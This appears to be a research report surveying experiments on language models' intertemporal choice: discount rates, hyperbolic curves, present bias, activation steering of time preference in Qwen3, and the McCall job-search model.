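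Twelve of the 16 models had a higher rate for a five-year delay than for a one-year delay. Neither a fixed cost nor standard hyperbolic discounting explains this, because both predict that the rate keeps falling as the delay grows. Many of the increases are small and may be noise, but Claude 4.5 Sonnet's rate rose from 5.7% to 9.0%.

Both randomness and this variation across delays lower the overall reliability score. A model that followed a hyperbolic curve perfectly would still score below 1, because no single interest rate would fit all its choices. Gemini 3 Pro Preview scored at least 0.89 at each delay separately but only 0.84 overall. A low overall score therefore does not prove that a model answers erratically.

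To check whether the results depended on the prompt, the researchers tried 36 names for the user on each of six models. The choice of model explained 97.9% of the variation in implied rates, and the names had no significant effect overall. That is reassuring, but adding a name is a very mild change. In this test, the researchers did not vary the model's role, the currency or the request for an explanation, and changes of that kind made a large difference to GPT-4 in 2023.

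### Advising a user and choosing for oneself

The two sets of experiments also gave the models different roles. Goli and Singh told GPT to imagine that it was a survey participant receiving the tokens. Fish and colleagues told the model to choose for a user, so its answer may be financial advice rather than its own preference.

Good advice depends more on the user's circumstances than on the adviser's patience. If a user can earn 5% on savings, a sensible adviser should recommend waiting a year for $110, even if the adviser would rather have $100 today. Most of the implied rates in EconEvals are between 4% and 8%, which looks more like an ordinary investment return than human impatience. Gemini 3 Pro Preview's explanation also reads like advice, since the model recommended the immediate $100 partly because the user's financial reserves were unknown.

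A model may also be guessing what the user would want. Gemini 3 Pro Preview's average implied rate was 13.0% with women's names and 12.3% with men's. Fish and colleagues note that this difference fits an assumption that women are less patient, which matches a large international survey. The other five models showed no significant gender difference.

Some evidence suggests that a model's role affects its choices. Ross and colleagues had GPT-4 choose between gambles while playing people of different ages, and then while advising them. It became less averse to losses when it played a teenager, but as an adviser it recommended less loss aversion to older people than to teenagers. The experiment did not involve delays, however, and none of the patience tests described here asked a model the same question in both roles.

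For a shopping or investment agent, the advice may be what matters, because the agent will make such choices for users. The advice is less informative about an agent in the middle of a long coding task, which has to weigh finishing now against doing the remaining work properly. Advice can also be time-inconsistent. In January, an adviser might tell a user to wait for a larger payment in July instead of taking a smaller one in June, and then in June tell them to take the smaller one.

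### Consistent budgets at a single moment

Economists also call choices "rational" when they are consistent in a way that has little to do with keeping plans. *The Emergence of Economic Rationality of GPT* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2023) tested how GPT-3.5 Turbo divided 100 points between a payment today and a payment in one month. The model did this 25 times at different exchange rates, and the researchers repeated the whole exercise 100 times.

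They then checked whether one set of preferences could explain all 25 choices. Suppose that in one round a point buys $1 today or 50 cents in a month, and the model takes $10 today and $45 later. In another round a point buys 50 cents today or $1 in a month, and the model takes $45 today and $10 later. In each round, it could have bought what it chose in the other and had 35 points left over. No one who prefers more money to less would do this if their preferences stayed the same.

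The researchers' score measures how much the budgets would have to shrink to remove such contradictions. A score of 1 means there are none, and 0.95 means a 5% cut would remove them. GPT-3.5 Turbo averaged 0.997, compared with 0.985 for people, and 89 of its 100 runs had no contradictions. The test is hard to pass by luck, since 99.9% of simulated random choosers contradicted themselves.

But the result depended on how the choices were presented. When the researchers stated prices as points per dollar instead of dollars per point, the average score fell to 0.884, even though the available choices were the same. When they offered 11 fixed options instead of allowing any division, it fell to 0.908. People's scores also fell, but by less.

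GPT-3.5 Turbo also looked patient in the original version. Chen and colleagues estimated that it gave money a month away about 98% of the weight of money today, compared with about 95% for people. But in Goli and Singh's experiment, the same model mostly refused to wait, whatever the interest rate. These results are so different that it makes little sense to describe GPT-3.5's patience without saying how it was measured.

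A perfect score on the test by Chen and colleagues would not show time consistency, because the two payment dates never moved. The present-biased person from the start of this report, with a beta of 0.8, could get a perfect score even though they reverse their plans when a payment comes near. Every choice is between today and next month, so they would give the later payment the same 80% weight each time and divide their points without contradiction.

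### Why these tests cannot show reversals

EconEvals shows that recent models, when choosing for a user, apply fairly stable interest rates that differ from model to model. But like the Kirby questionnaire, it always makes the sooner payment immediate, so it can't detect a preference reversal.

GPT-4o's existing answers don't show whether its preference would reverse if both payments were delayed. Its rate of 12.7% for a one-month wait means that it needs about $101.06 in a month to give up $100 now, so it would usually turn down $100.80. Suppose the choice were instead between $100 in six months and $100.80 in seven. If its high rate comes from the appeal of immediate money, GPT-4o should become more patient, and at a rate of 6% it would reverse its preference and wait for the $100.80. If it discounts steeply over any one-month gap, whenever the gap begins, it would still take the $100.

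The fixed cost of waiting could also produce a reversal. If any delayed payment costs the user a dollar's worth of trouble, the cost cancels out when both payments are months away, because it applies to both. Once the first payment is due, the cost applies only to the second, and the model may switch to the sooner money without giving the present any special weight.

Goli and Singh kept the sooner payment a month away in every question to avoid complications from present bias. Their design therefore leaves out the comparison with an immediate payment that would reveal this bias. Ross and colleagues always offered the smaller sum immediately, as did Fish and colleagues.

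In *Behavioral Economics of AI*, Bini, Cong and colleagues (2026) came closer to testing for time inconsistency, with a question based on a standard example of hyperbolic discounting. They classified GPT-4's answers as rational in all 100 trials, while Claude 3 Opus and Gemini 1.5 Pro gave the irrational answer typical of humans every time. Despite its extreme impatience in 2023, GPT-4 did not show time inconsistency on this question, although a single question is weak evidence about a model's preferences in general.

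The comparison missing from EconEvals would be easy to add. Researchers could keep the one-month gap and offer $100 now, in six months or in a year, each time against the same range of larger sums paid a month later. If a model's break-even sum fell when both payments moved into the future, then for some offers between the two break-even sums, one session would plan to wait and a fresh session months later would take the $100.

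## Whether the models discount hyperbolically

Researchers can also look for time inconsistency in the shape of a model's discount function. If a model's choices imply a higher discount rate for short waits than for long ones, its preferences may reverse as time passes.

This inference holds only if the model discounts each payment by its delay from today. If its discounting depends instead on the length of the gap between the payments, as Read found in people, delaying both payments equally won't change its choice.

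### GPT-4o's discount curve

The main evidence for hyperbolic discounting in language models comes from *Utility Engineering* (2025), a study of whether models have consistent values. The researchers offered each model a choice between $1,000 now and a sum from $500 to $30,000 after one to 60 months. For each delay, they estimated the later sum that the model would choose half the time. If that sum is $1,250 for a one-year delay, the model values a dollar a year away at 80 cents. The researchers then fitted an exponential and a hyperbolic curve to these values and compared the average errors.

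GPT-4o's answers followed the hyperbolic curve closely and the exponential one poorly. Most experiments in the study used 33 chat models released by the end of 2024, from Qwen2.5-0.5B to Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1 405B, but the researchers excluded models without a consistent curve from the discounting analysis. Among the remaining models, those with higher scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge, fitted the hyperbolic curve better, with a correlation of −0.58 between score and error. For the exponential curve the correlation was 0.09, so that fit barely changed with capability. If stronger models had just answered less randomly, both curves should have fitted them better, so the difference is evidence about the shape of their discounting.

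A hyperbolic curve can fit better than an exponential one and still be the wrong function. *Theory as data compression* (2026) describes another discount function, constant sensitivity, which has the same number of adjustable parameters as the hyperbolic function but lets impatience either rise or fall with delay. *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model* raises the possibility that AI agents need different functions from people. This objection matters less for preference reversals, because any discount function whose rate falls with delay predicts them for some pairs of payments.

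The excluded models are a bigger problem. *Sparks of Rationality* (2026) measured how often models waited for rewards of about $25, $55 or $85 at different delays. A sensible chooser waits more often as the extra money grows and less often as the delay grows. Most models, including several that reason before answering, didn't show this pattern. For such a model, the best-fitting curve is a poor predictor of its choices.

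GPT-4o's curve also looks different in the experiment by Fish and colleagues, where its annual discount rate was 12.7% over one month, 5.7% over one year and 6.0% over five years. A hyperbolic curve that matched the one-year rate would give 5.9% for one month and 5.1% for five years, both too low. At GPT-4o's overall rate of 6.7%, exponential and hyperbolic curves that agree at five years have discount factors that differ by at most about 0.012 before then. The exponential curve could therefore fit badly in *Utility Engineering* only if GPT-4o discounted much more steeply there. How steeply it discounts, and perhaps the shape of its curve, seems to depend on the question.

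The researchers take the hyperbolic shape as a sign that larger models place considerable weight on the future. This doesn't follow, because a hyperbolic curve can be steep. With a k of 0.02 per day, for example, a hyperbolic discounter values $1,000 in five years at about $27 today. The experiment also could not observe preference reversals, because its $1,000 option was always available immediately, with no front-end delay.

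One check in the study is relevant to long tasks. The researchers asked GPT-4o-mini preference questions after increasing amounts of text from software engineering problems, and its ratings of seven outcomes hardly changed over ten checkpoints. This mildly supports assuming that a model answers the same way later in a task. However, the questions did not involve delays, and the model was reading supplied text rather than doing a long task itself.

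### Estimating present bias from two answers

Erdem and Pobbathi Ashok (2025), in *Artificial Finance*, tried to measure present bias directly with the beta-delta model. They put 14 financial questions to seven models: GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, GPT-4.5, o1, o3-mini, Gemini 2.0 Flash and DeepSeek R1. Each model answered 100 times, with no memory of earlier sessions. Two questions asked what sum would be as attractive as $100 now, one for a payment in one year and the other for a payment in ten years.

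Call the one-year sum X and the ten-year sum Y. With a year as the period, the two answers give two equations:

- 100 = β × δ × X
- 100 = β × δ^10 × Y

Dividing the second equation by the first removes β and leaves 1 = δ^9 × Y/X, so δ = (X/Y)^(1/9). The first equation then gives β = 100/(δX).

Erdem and Pobbathi Ashok compared the results with survey answers from 53 countries and concluded that the models had higher betas and deltas than almost every country. They also reported deltas above 1 for o3-mini, GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and DeepSeek R1. A delta above 1 would mean that money becomes more valuable with each additional year of delay, and they took this as a sign that the models were not reasoning coherently.

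But their own table of median answers rules these deltas out. The seven models' one-year answers run from $100 to $110 and their ten-year answers from $150 to $310. Delta exceeds 1 only if a model's one-year answer is higher than its ten-year answer, and none was. With these ranges, delta can be at most (110/150)^(1/9), or 0.97, and at least (100/310)^(1/9), or 0.88.

Taking the median of per-trial deltas would hardly explain the reported figures. About half of a model's trials would need a ten-year answer below the one-year answer, while its median ten-year answer stayed at $150 or more. That is barely possible for one model with sharply split answers, but not plausible for four. Inverting the fraction doesn't explain the figures either, since it would push all seven deltas above 1. The mistake seems to be in the analysis, so the reported deltas are not evidence that the models reasoned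 badly.

The reported betas have a related problem. Erdem and Pobbathi Ashok say that only Gemini had a beta above 1, at 1.13, which answers of $100 and $310 would produce. But the seven one-year answers average $103.6, so they total about $725. That is the lowest total possible when the lowest answer is $100, the median is $105 and the highest is $110, and it occurs only if three models answered $100, three answered $105 and one answered $110.

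A model that answers $100 does not discount the first year. Its beta is 1/delta, which is above 1 because every model asked for at least $150 in ten years. So at least three of the seven models had a beta above 1, the opposite of present bias. An overestimated delta would hide this by lowering the calculated beta, which is found by dividing by delta.

Even a correct calculation would not show that these models favour the future over the present, because both questions compare a later payment with money now and neither compares two later payments. The estimate also assumes that delta stays the same from the first year to the tenth, so anything that changes a model's discount rate between those years affects the estimate of beta. The prompt told the models that no calculation was necessary, so the answer of $100 in a year may just be careless.

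### How simple interest imitates present bias

An arithmetic shortcut can also change the beta. The table shows the results of applying the same formulas to choosers who use a fixed rule to set how much extra they require for waiting.

| Rule | One-year answer | Ten-year answer | Delta | Beta |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% compound interest | $105 | $162.89 | 0.952 | 1.00 |
| 5% simple interest | $105 | $150 | 0.961 | 0.99 |
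| 10% compound interest | $110 | $259.37 | 0.909 | 1.00 |
| 10% simple interest | $110 | $200 | 0.936 | 0.97 |
| 5% for one year, 10% compound for ten | $105 | $259.37 | 0.904 | 1.05 |
| $100 for every year of waiting | $200 | $1,100 | 0.827 | 0.60 |

At 5%, a chooser who uses simple interest gets a beta of about 0.99 instead of exactly 1. This chooser has no special preference for immediate rewards, but the formula makes it look slightly present-biased. The effect grows with the rate, and someone who wants an extra $100 for each year of waiting gets a beta of 0.60.

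The models' answers suggest they used interest formulas. Their lowest ten-year answer, $150, is what $100 becomes after ten years of simple interest at 5%. The median ten-year answer, $259, is what $100 becomes with compound interest at 10%. The published table doesn't pair each model's two answers, but a model that gave the median answer to both questions would have a beta of 1.05, apparently because it switched from a 5% rate to 10%.

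The same problem may affect people. Across the 53 countries and seven models together, the median answers were $200 and $1,000, which give a beta of about 0.60. This looks like strong present bias, but someone who added $100 a year would give similar answers.

The shortcut could also explain GPT-4o's curve, because simple interest and hyperbolic discounting share a formula. At ordinary rates the shortcut would be hard to notice, since over five years at 5%, $1,000 grows to $1,250 with simple interest and $1,276 with compound interest. The two curves clearly differ at the much higher rates GPT-4o seems to have used.

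Whether the shortcut causes real reversals depends on how the model applies it. Suppose a model uses 5% simple interest to choose between $100 in nine years and $104 in ten. It might convert both payments to today's value, getting 100/1.45 = $68.97 and 104/1.5 = $69.33, and plan to wait for the $104. Nine years later, a fresh session compares $100 with 104/1.05 = $99.05 and takes the $100. This reversal would disrupt a plan as much as one caused by temptation.

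But the model might instead choose the $100 at both dates, because waiting the extra year earns only 4%, less than the 5% it requires. Two models could therefore give identical answers to every question about money now or later and still differ in whether they keep their plans.

### Explanations that cite the economics

Mazyaki and colleagues gave 12 models, including GPT-4o, DeepSeek-Reasoner and Qwen3-235B, a list of eight questions, each a choice between two payments. Option A paid out in one week, and its amount fell from 20 cents in the first question to 13 cents in the eighth. Option B was always 20 cents in four weeks. The models had to reply with only the number of the question at which they first switched to Option B.

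The earlier payment in every choice on this list is a week away, and no matching list offers an immediate payment, so the design can't detect present bias. The list is also too coarse to distinguish between ordinary interest rates. Waiting three weeks for 20 cents instead of 19 earns 5.3%, or more than 140% a year with compounding. A model with a discount rate of 5% a year and one with a rate of 100% would both switch at the second question.

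The experiment is more informative about how easily a prompt shifts the answers. Mazyaki and colleagues converted the answers into discount factors, which could differ by at most 0.33 (0.95 minus 0.62) between the future-oriented and present-oriented prompts. Only DeepSeek-Reasoner and grok-3-mini came close to that difference. GPT-4o shifted in the wrong direction, discounting more when told to be future-oriented. Grok-3 and Gemma 3 gave the same answer in every trial, while Llama 3.1 8B's answers to the same question were scattered.

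The researchers also asked models to explain their choices. A DeepSeek model had switched at question 7, where waiting raises the payment from 14 cents to 20. It replied that it had no preferences of its own and had estimated what a typical person would do. It cited David Laibson's work on hyperbolic discounting and said it had aimed for a believable answer. A Qwen3 model similarly described its answer as a simulation of a plausible human decision.

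These explanations suggest imitation, but DeepSeek's doesn't fit its answer very well. The explanation includes the point that people are more patient when both rewards are in the future. Both rewards are in the future in every choice on the list, so a faithful imitation should have been fairly patient, yet the model turned down a 33% return over three weeks at question 6. The explanation also gives the increase from 14 to 20 cents as about 30%, when it is 43%. On another attempt, the model switched at question 5.

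One reason may be that the model treated a payment in one week as immediate, since it described the payment that way. Several other models also called it "immediate", so a researcher who relies on a one-week front-end delay should check that the model takes the delay into account. But the model may also have made up this explanation afterwards, since the original prompt allowed only a number in reply.

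Other models explained their answers with arithmetic. One switched at question 3 because waiting three weeks earned 2 cents on 18, or 11.1%, which it divided by three to get about 3.7% a week. This is simple interest applied only to the gap between the payments. The calculation would be the same if the payments were due today and in three weeks, so this rule produces no reversals. Another model applied compound discounting but used an exponent of three for a payment four weeks away.

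### Where a hyperbolic shape could come from

The most obvious source of the models' discounting is imitation of people. *Utility Engineering* reports that models' values become more alike as the models grow, and suggests that overlapping training text is the cause. That finding is about values in general, so it doesn't show that discounting comes from training text. The answers in *Artificial Finance* count against a simple version of the imitation explanation, because a model that imitated the typical survey respondent would have asked for about $200 in a year, and the models asked for $100 to $110.

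Models could also pick up the preferences of the human raters who give feedback during training. Erdem and Pobbathi Ashok found that the models' answers most resembled those from Tanzania, and speculated that AI companies' use of raters in East Africa might explain this. They conceded that they couldn't establish a causal link without access to the training data. The similarity also comes largely from the questions about risk, so it is weak evidence about patience.

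A model might instead recognise a standard textbook example of present bias and give the human answer that usually accompanies it. This could be why Claude 3 Opus and Gemini 1.5 Pro gave that answer every time in the experiment by Bini and colleagues. Researchers could test this by keeping the amounts and delays but replacing the dollars with something textbooks don't use, such as hours of computing time. The reversal should disappear if the model was only recalling the example, but if it was using simple interest, the reversal should remain until the researchers supplied the compounded values.

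A model might also treat long delays as shorter than they are. *Functional Characterization of Choice-Implied Subjective Time in Intertemporal Financial Decisions* (2026) sets out the mathematics for people. Suppose someone discounts exponentially over perceived time, which grows logarithmically with the real delay D, as a × ln(1 + bD). The value of a reward of size A is then A × (1 + bD)^(−ra), where r is the discount rate on perceived time. When ra equals 1, this is the ordinary hyperbolic formula with b in place of k. If the person measures perceived time afresh at each moment, a week that seemed short from a month away will seem long once it begins, so their preferences can reverse.

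Training that rewards quick answers might also make models discount, but this is more speculative, and the studies of money choices don't test it. Such training would not necessarily produce a hyperbolic curve. If it subtracts a fixed penalty for every step, a model should learn to hurry, but the penalty for ten more steps is the same whether the model considers them at the start of the task or just before taking them. If it shrinks the reward by a fixed proportion per step, the discounting is exponential. Neither kind of training gives the model a reason to abandon its plan.

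Short training episodes might be more likely to cause something like present bias. If a model earns reward only for what it finishes within an episode, it may learn to neglect anything that happens afterward. The value it places on outcomes would then drop sharply at the end of the session, rather like the drop a low beta produces. Questions about dollars in a year are unlikely to reveal this, because the model answers them at once and the session ends. An experimenter would have to make the agent wait for a reward, and vary whether the reward arrived before or after the session ended.

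## A questionnaire, a reasoning test and a look inside one small model

GPT-4o looked far more impatient in one study than in another, but those studies used different sums, delays and prompts. *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model*, by Ian Rios-Sialer and colleagues, measured patience in several ways within one project, mainly in small open models from Alibaba's Qwen3 family. The results conflict so much that the smaller models may not have a single discount function.

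### The questionnaire and the search for a switching point

Rios-Sialer and colleagues gave the Kirby questionnaire to Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-8B. The prompt described the model as a 35-year-old with a stable job and average finances, and the model had to answer "now" or "later". Qwen3-4B's answers best fitted a k of 0.0025 and Qwen3-8B's a k of 0.0016. Two larger models, listed only as "Gemini" and "Claude", also scored 0.0016. The average control in Kirby's study had a k of 0.013, so the models looked five to eight times more patient.

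They were still much less patient than the models in EconEvals. A k of 0.0016 per day means requiring 58% more money to wait a year, while most of those models had implied rates of 4% to 8%. Someone with a rate of 5% would have chosen to wait on all 27 items of the questionnaire.

The researchers then looked for the exact later sum at which each model switched its answer. For each of the 27 questions, they kept the immediate sum and the delay fixed and raised or lowered the later sum, up to 20 times the immediate sum, until the answer changed. They did this once with one-word answers and once with the model writing out its reasoning first.

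When Qwen3-4B reasoned in writing, it sometimes never switched to the later sum. It took $31 today over $620 in seven days, which implies a k of at least (620/31 − 1)/7, or about 2.7 per day. That is more than a thousand times its questionnaire score. At a k of 2.7, $100 due tomorrow is worth $27 today. When the later sum was $85, the model's reasons for refusing it included inflation over the coming week. In the persona of a heroin user, it also took $20 today over $400 in seven days, which implies the same minimum k.

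Rios-Sialer and colleagues call this extreme present bias, but with the smaller sum always immediate, the refusals show only impatience.

Written reasoning explains only part of the conflict. When Qwen3-4B answered in one word, as it had on the questionnaire, its switching points gave a median k of 0.018, seven times its questionnaire score and slightly above the human average.

Both figures can be correct, because a questionnaire answer shows only whether the switching point lies above or below the sum on offer. A chooser who wants 25% more money however long the wait would score as perfectly consistent on the questionnaire, since a k of about 0.004 fits all 27 answers. The search would give the same chooser a k of 0.036 for a seven-day wait and 0.0013 for a 186-day wait. The questionnaire misses this variation because it pairs short waits with large premiums and long waits with small ones.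 A model can therefore get a high consistency score even if its k is far from constant.

### Opposite effects of written reasoning

The table shows how many of the 27 questions had a switching point, followed by the median k of those that did.

| Model and persona | Questionnaire k | One-word answers | Written reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, default | 0.0025 | 26, median 0.018 | 10, median 0.037 |
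| Qwen3-4B, heroin user | 0.0041 | 24, median 0.033 | 3, median 0.117 |
| Qwen3-8B, default | 0.0016 | 8, median 0.057 | 12, median 0.046 |
| Qwen3-8B, heroin user | 0.0025 | 9, median 0.002 | 13, median 0.012 |

Writing out its reasoning made Qwen3-4B choose the later sum less often. It wrote nearly the same sentence for question after question, about money today being useful for immediate needs or opportunities. The size of the later sum often made no difference.

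Qwen3-8B had more switching points when it wrote out its reasoning, and it became surprisingly patient in the role of a heroin user. It chose to wait on 22 of the 27 original questions, whereas someone with the average k of Kirby's heroin users would wait on nine. Its stated reason was that delaying gratification might help it stay focused on recovery. It even chose to wait 117 days for $54 that it could have had at once. The researchers suggest that the model drew on the advice to exercise self-control in writing about addiction recovery. If so, its answers reflected that advice more than the behaviour of heroin users.

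This case also makes the missing switching points harder to interpret. The researchers treat them as a sign of extreme present bias, which fits Qwen3-4B's refusals. But a model that would wait even without extra money has no switching point either. Qwen3-8B waited on roughly two-thirds of the questionnaire, so at least some of the 19 switching points missing when it gave one-word answers probably come from too much patience.

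None of these differences come from random sampling, because the models always produced the most likely next word and so gave the same answer to the same prompt. But their reasoning was a poor guide to their answers. Answering as a heroin user, Qwen3-4B took $47 today over $924 in 160 days, but chose to wait when the later sum was $925. A switch at some amount is expected, but the model's reasoning supported taking the money today in both cases.

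### A deadline that only one option can meet

Most of the study concerns Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507, a later version of Qwen3-4B that never uses a separate reasoning stage. Rios-Sialer and colleagues tested whether this model and 29 others could take a deadline into account. Each model chose between $20,000 in six months and either $100,000, $300,000 or $500,000 in ten years. Most prompts told the model to pick the option with the greatest benefit for a stated time horizon, from one month to 50 years. The researchers varied the order of the options, their labels and the description of the situation, which made 960 prompts per model.

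With a horizon of one, two or five years, only the $20,000 can arrive in time, so a model should choose it however patient the model is. The coherence score is the share of these prompts on which the model chooses the $20,000.

Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507 chose the sum that could not arrive in time on 47% of the one-year prompts, 50% of the two-year prompts and 53% of the five-year prompts. It usually took whichever option came first rather than choosing at random. When the researchers swapped the order of the options, its answer changed in at least 94% of cases. Its error rate would therefore have been close to zero if the $20,000 had always come first, and close to 100% if it had always come second. Fish and colleagues reversed the order in half their EconEvals trials, so a habit like this would have lowered a model's reliability score.

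The original Qwen3-4B did even worse, scoring 24%. It chose the ten-year sum more often as the deadline got longer, from 55% of the time at one year to 92% at five years, as if a longer deadline were a reason to pick the longer option.

Several frontier models scored between 95% and 100%, including Claude Opus 4.7, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-5.4 and o3. The researchers argue that the Claude models did so by following a simple rule of taking the $20,000 for any horizon under ten years and the larger sum otherwise. The Claude models chose the larger sum at most 3% of the time when the horizon was under ten years and about 99% of the time when it was ten years.

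For the smaller Claude models, this pattern broke down at 20 and 50 years, when both sums arrive in time and the larger one is normally the better choice. Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 instead began to choose by the order in which the options were listed, as they also did when the prompt gave no deadline. With no deadline, Sonnet 4.6 chose the larger sum 94% of the time when it was listed second and 17% when it was listed first, so its overall figure of 55% doesn't indicate a moderate preference for waiting. Claude Opus 4.7 still chose the larger sum at least 97% of the time at 20 and 50 years.

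The evidence that Opus 4.7 used a shortcut is weak. Its cutoff falls exactly where the ten-year payment becomes possible, so a model that reasoned correctly about delivery dates would give the same answers. Researchers could distinguish between the two explanations by moving the larger payment to three years and checking whether the cutoff moved with it.

Qwen3-4B's answers to the prompts without a deadline also conflict with the questionnaire search. It chose $100,000 in ten years over $20,000 in six months 97% of the time. Under the hyperbolic formula, that choice requires a k below about 0.0015, while its refusal of $620 in a week requires a k of at least 2.7. The beta-delta model could fit both choices only with a beta of about 0.05 or less, far below the human estimates described earlier.

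Present bias could produce this difference, but the amounts, the model's role and the wording also changed between the two tests. Only a test that kept the $31 and $620 and added a front-end delay could isolate the effect of present bias.

### Finding and shifting the preference inside the model

A language model processes text in layers. For every token, each layer produces a list of numbers, called activations, which the next layer takes as input. Rios-Sialer and colleagues tried to find which of the 36 layers in Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507 determine whether the model chooses a short-term or a long-term option.

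The researchers first trained a simple classifier to tell from the activations which kind of option the model had just read. The options contained no words about time. One pair, for example, contrasted firefighting and troubleshooting with building a company's culture. At layer 26, the classifier was right 99.2% of the time. The information is therefore present at that layer, but the model may not use it when choosing.

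To test which components the model uses to choose, the researchers ran it on pairs of prompts that led to different choices. In one pair, the model chose $20,000 in six months when the prompt included a time horizon of eight months, and $500,000 in ten years when that line was removed. They copied one component's activations from one run into the other and measured how much the choice shifted. Across 71 pairs, the attention component of layer 24, which brings in information from earlier in the text, had one of the largest effects. Several other methods also pointed to layers 17 to 35.

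The activations in these layers were ordered by time horizon, from seconds to centuries, so they contained much more information about the deadline than the model's choices reflected. The model's choice became clearly visible only in the few tokens between the end of the user's message and the start of the reply.

The researchers then tried to change the preference by steering, which means adding a vector to the model's activations as it runs. They calculated the vector by subtracting the average activations for short-term options from the average for long-term options. Steering worked best at layers 19 to 22, several layers before the one where the classifier was most accurate.

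At the best setting, steering made the long-term answer about 3.4 times more likely relative to the short-term one. This figure is an average per token over 20 test prompts, so it doesn't measure how often the model would have changed its choice. A typical prompt contrasted products to ship this quarter with technologies that matter in 20 years, and the prompts weren't about money. In free-form advice, steering towards the long term made the model write more about resilience and redesign, while steering towards the short term made it write about urgent steps. With a slightly stronger vector, the text became incoherent.

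The vector may also encode more than a preference about time. Long-term options tend to be more abstract and strategic than short-term ones, so adding the vector could make the model favour abstract, strategic answers regardless of the dates.

Mráz and Shenk (2026), in *Intertemporal Preference Steering in Qwen3 via Contrastive Activation Addition*, addressed part of this problem by testing a similar vector on money. Shenk worked on both studies, so they are not fully independent. Mráz and Shenk asked the larger Qwen3-32B whether a user should take one sum now or another after a delay of between an hour and ten years. Without steering, the later sum had to be 2.67 times the immediate one, on average, before the model recommended waiting. Steering towards the short term raised this ratio to 8.34, and steering towards the long term lowered it to 1.12. Random vectors of the same size had smaller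 effects with no consistent direction.

The vector seems to have changed the discount rate more than it changed present bias. Stronger present bias (a lower beta) would have affected payments due in an hour as much as those due in ten years, but Mráz and Shenk found that most of the change came at long delays. At ten years, the required ratio was more than 56 times higher with short-term steering than with long-term steering. But the smaller sum was always available immediately, so they couldn't test whether a steered model would reverse its preference.

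It is also unclear how far the layer-by-layer findings extend to larger models. Rios-Sialer and colleagues repeated the copying experiment on nine Qwen3 models with up to 14 billion parameters. The most important attention layers were always about 60% to 70% of the way through the model. Copying the best layer restored around 90% of the original choice in the smallest models but only 20% to 30% in those with at least four billion parameters, so larger models seem to spread the decision over more components. Each of these experiments used a single question and answer, and the researchers warn that the activations might change over many turns.

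Successful steering also doesn't show that a model has one stable preference. The same vector could make a model more patient in every format even if, before steering, the model was more patient in some formats than in others.

### Whether there is a discount function to test

Even within one format, most models in *Sparks of Rationality*, including versions of Llama 3.1 and Olmo 3, did not trade money against delay sensibly. The researchers modelled the chance of waiting as P = σ(a + b·d + c·r), where d is the time between the payments, r is the premium for waiting as a share of the sooner sum, and σ turns any number into a probability. A sensible chooser is less likely to wait as the delay grows (negative b) and more likely to wait as the premium grows (positive c).

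For Qwen3-4B with reasoning switched on, the fitted formula implied that the model needed less extra money for longer waits. Qwen3-8B showed the expected pattern on the same questions, with and without reasoning, so the choice of offers doesn't explain the result. In Qwen3-4B and the reasoning version of Olmo 3 7B, willingness to wait often didn't even rise steadily with the premium per day.

Reasoning did make other choices more orderly. With reasoning on, Qwen3-4B accepted gambles almost exactly when their average payoff was higher than the guaranteed sum. Choices about time seem harder, perhaps because the prompt doesn't supply an interest rate. When Qwen3-8B was asked to choose between $100 today and $105 tomorrow, it worked out that $100 would earn about five cents overnight at a realistic rate, so waiting was better. It then went back and forth about the missing rate and answered "Indifferent".

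The experiment included a comparison that most of these studies lack. It offered the same pairs of sums, such as $20 and $25, today and in two weeks, in two and four weeks, and in four and six weeks. The answers could therefore reveal violations of stationarity, but the fitted formula can't, because its only measure of time is the gap between the payments, so it gives the same result for all three versions. Qwen3-8B's answers would be the most useful to reanalyse, since its choices at least follow a normal trade-off.

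People's measured patience also depends on the test. *Does cross-modal discounting generalize to non-WEIRD cultures?* (2025) tested people in the United States and Japan and found a correlation of only −0.34 between k from the Kirby questionnaire and another measure of willingness to wait. Some disagreement between tests is therefore normal, but a thousandfold difference in k is hard to explain by ordinary measurement error.

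A test of time consistency compares two choices and assumes that the same preferences produced both. If a new wording or a request for reasoning can change k this much, a difference between a planning answer and a follow-up answer may have nothing to do with the passage of time. A model like Qwen3-4B may have no single discount function to test for consistency. Researchers can still keep the format fixed, balance the order of the options and change only the dates, but the result would apply only to that format.

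The format of an agent's output usually changes during a long task. It may write its plan as a short list and later decide what to do after several paragraphs of reasoning about an error message. Qwen3-4B could plan to wait when it answers in one word, then decide to take the money after reasoning at length when the time comes. The plan would fail just as it would under present bias, but making the reward less immediate wouldn't prevent the failure.

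The evidence for such extreme instability comes mainly from models with eight billion parameters or fewer. GPT-5's reliability score of 0.98 in EconEvals and Claude Opus 4.7's steady answers about deadlines suggest that larger, newer models come closer to having one set of time preferences, at least for questions about money.

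## Patience inferred from job search and repeated games

An agent working on a task may have to decide whether to accept what it has found or keep looking for something better, such as a faster algorithm or a cheaper supplier. Such decisions are more common than choices between two dated payments, which agents rarely face. Economists infer people's patience from when they stop looking. Language models tested this way looked far less patient than other models had on questionnaires.

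### When to accept a job offer

The economist John McCall published the standard model of this kind of decision in 1970. In it, an unemployed worker receives one job offer a day. A worker who accepts earns the offered wage every day from then on, while one who refuses receives an unemployment benefit for that day and a new offer the next. The worker knows how offers are distributed but not what the next one will be.

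Refusing an offer costs money today but may lead to a permanently higher wage, so patient workers refuse more offers. The best strategy is to set a reservation wage, the lowest offer the worker accepts. Let w be the offer, b the benefit, δ the daily discount factor and R the reservation wage.

- Accepting is worth w + δw + δ²w and so on, which adds up to w/(1 − δ).
- Refusing is worth b today, plus δ times the expected value of tomorrow. Tomorrow the worker will either accept an offer above R or be in a position worth as much as a job at R, so that expected value is E[max(w, R)]/(1 − δ).
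- At the reservation wage, accepting and refusing are worth the same, so R/(1 − δ) = b + δE[max(w, R)]/(1 − δ).

This simplifies to R − b = δ/(1 − δ) × E[max(w − R, 0)]. The left side is what the worker loses today by refusing an offer of R. The right side is the improvement the worker can expect from tomorrow's offer, added up over all the days that follow.

If offers are equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 100 and the benefit is 40, the expected improvement over a reservation wage R is (100 − R)²/200. A worker with a discount factor of 0.5 then has a reservation wage of about 52 and accepts almost half of all offers. With a discount factor of 0.95, the reservation wage rises to about 80 and the worker accepts only one offer in five. A worker who ignores the future accepts anything above 40.

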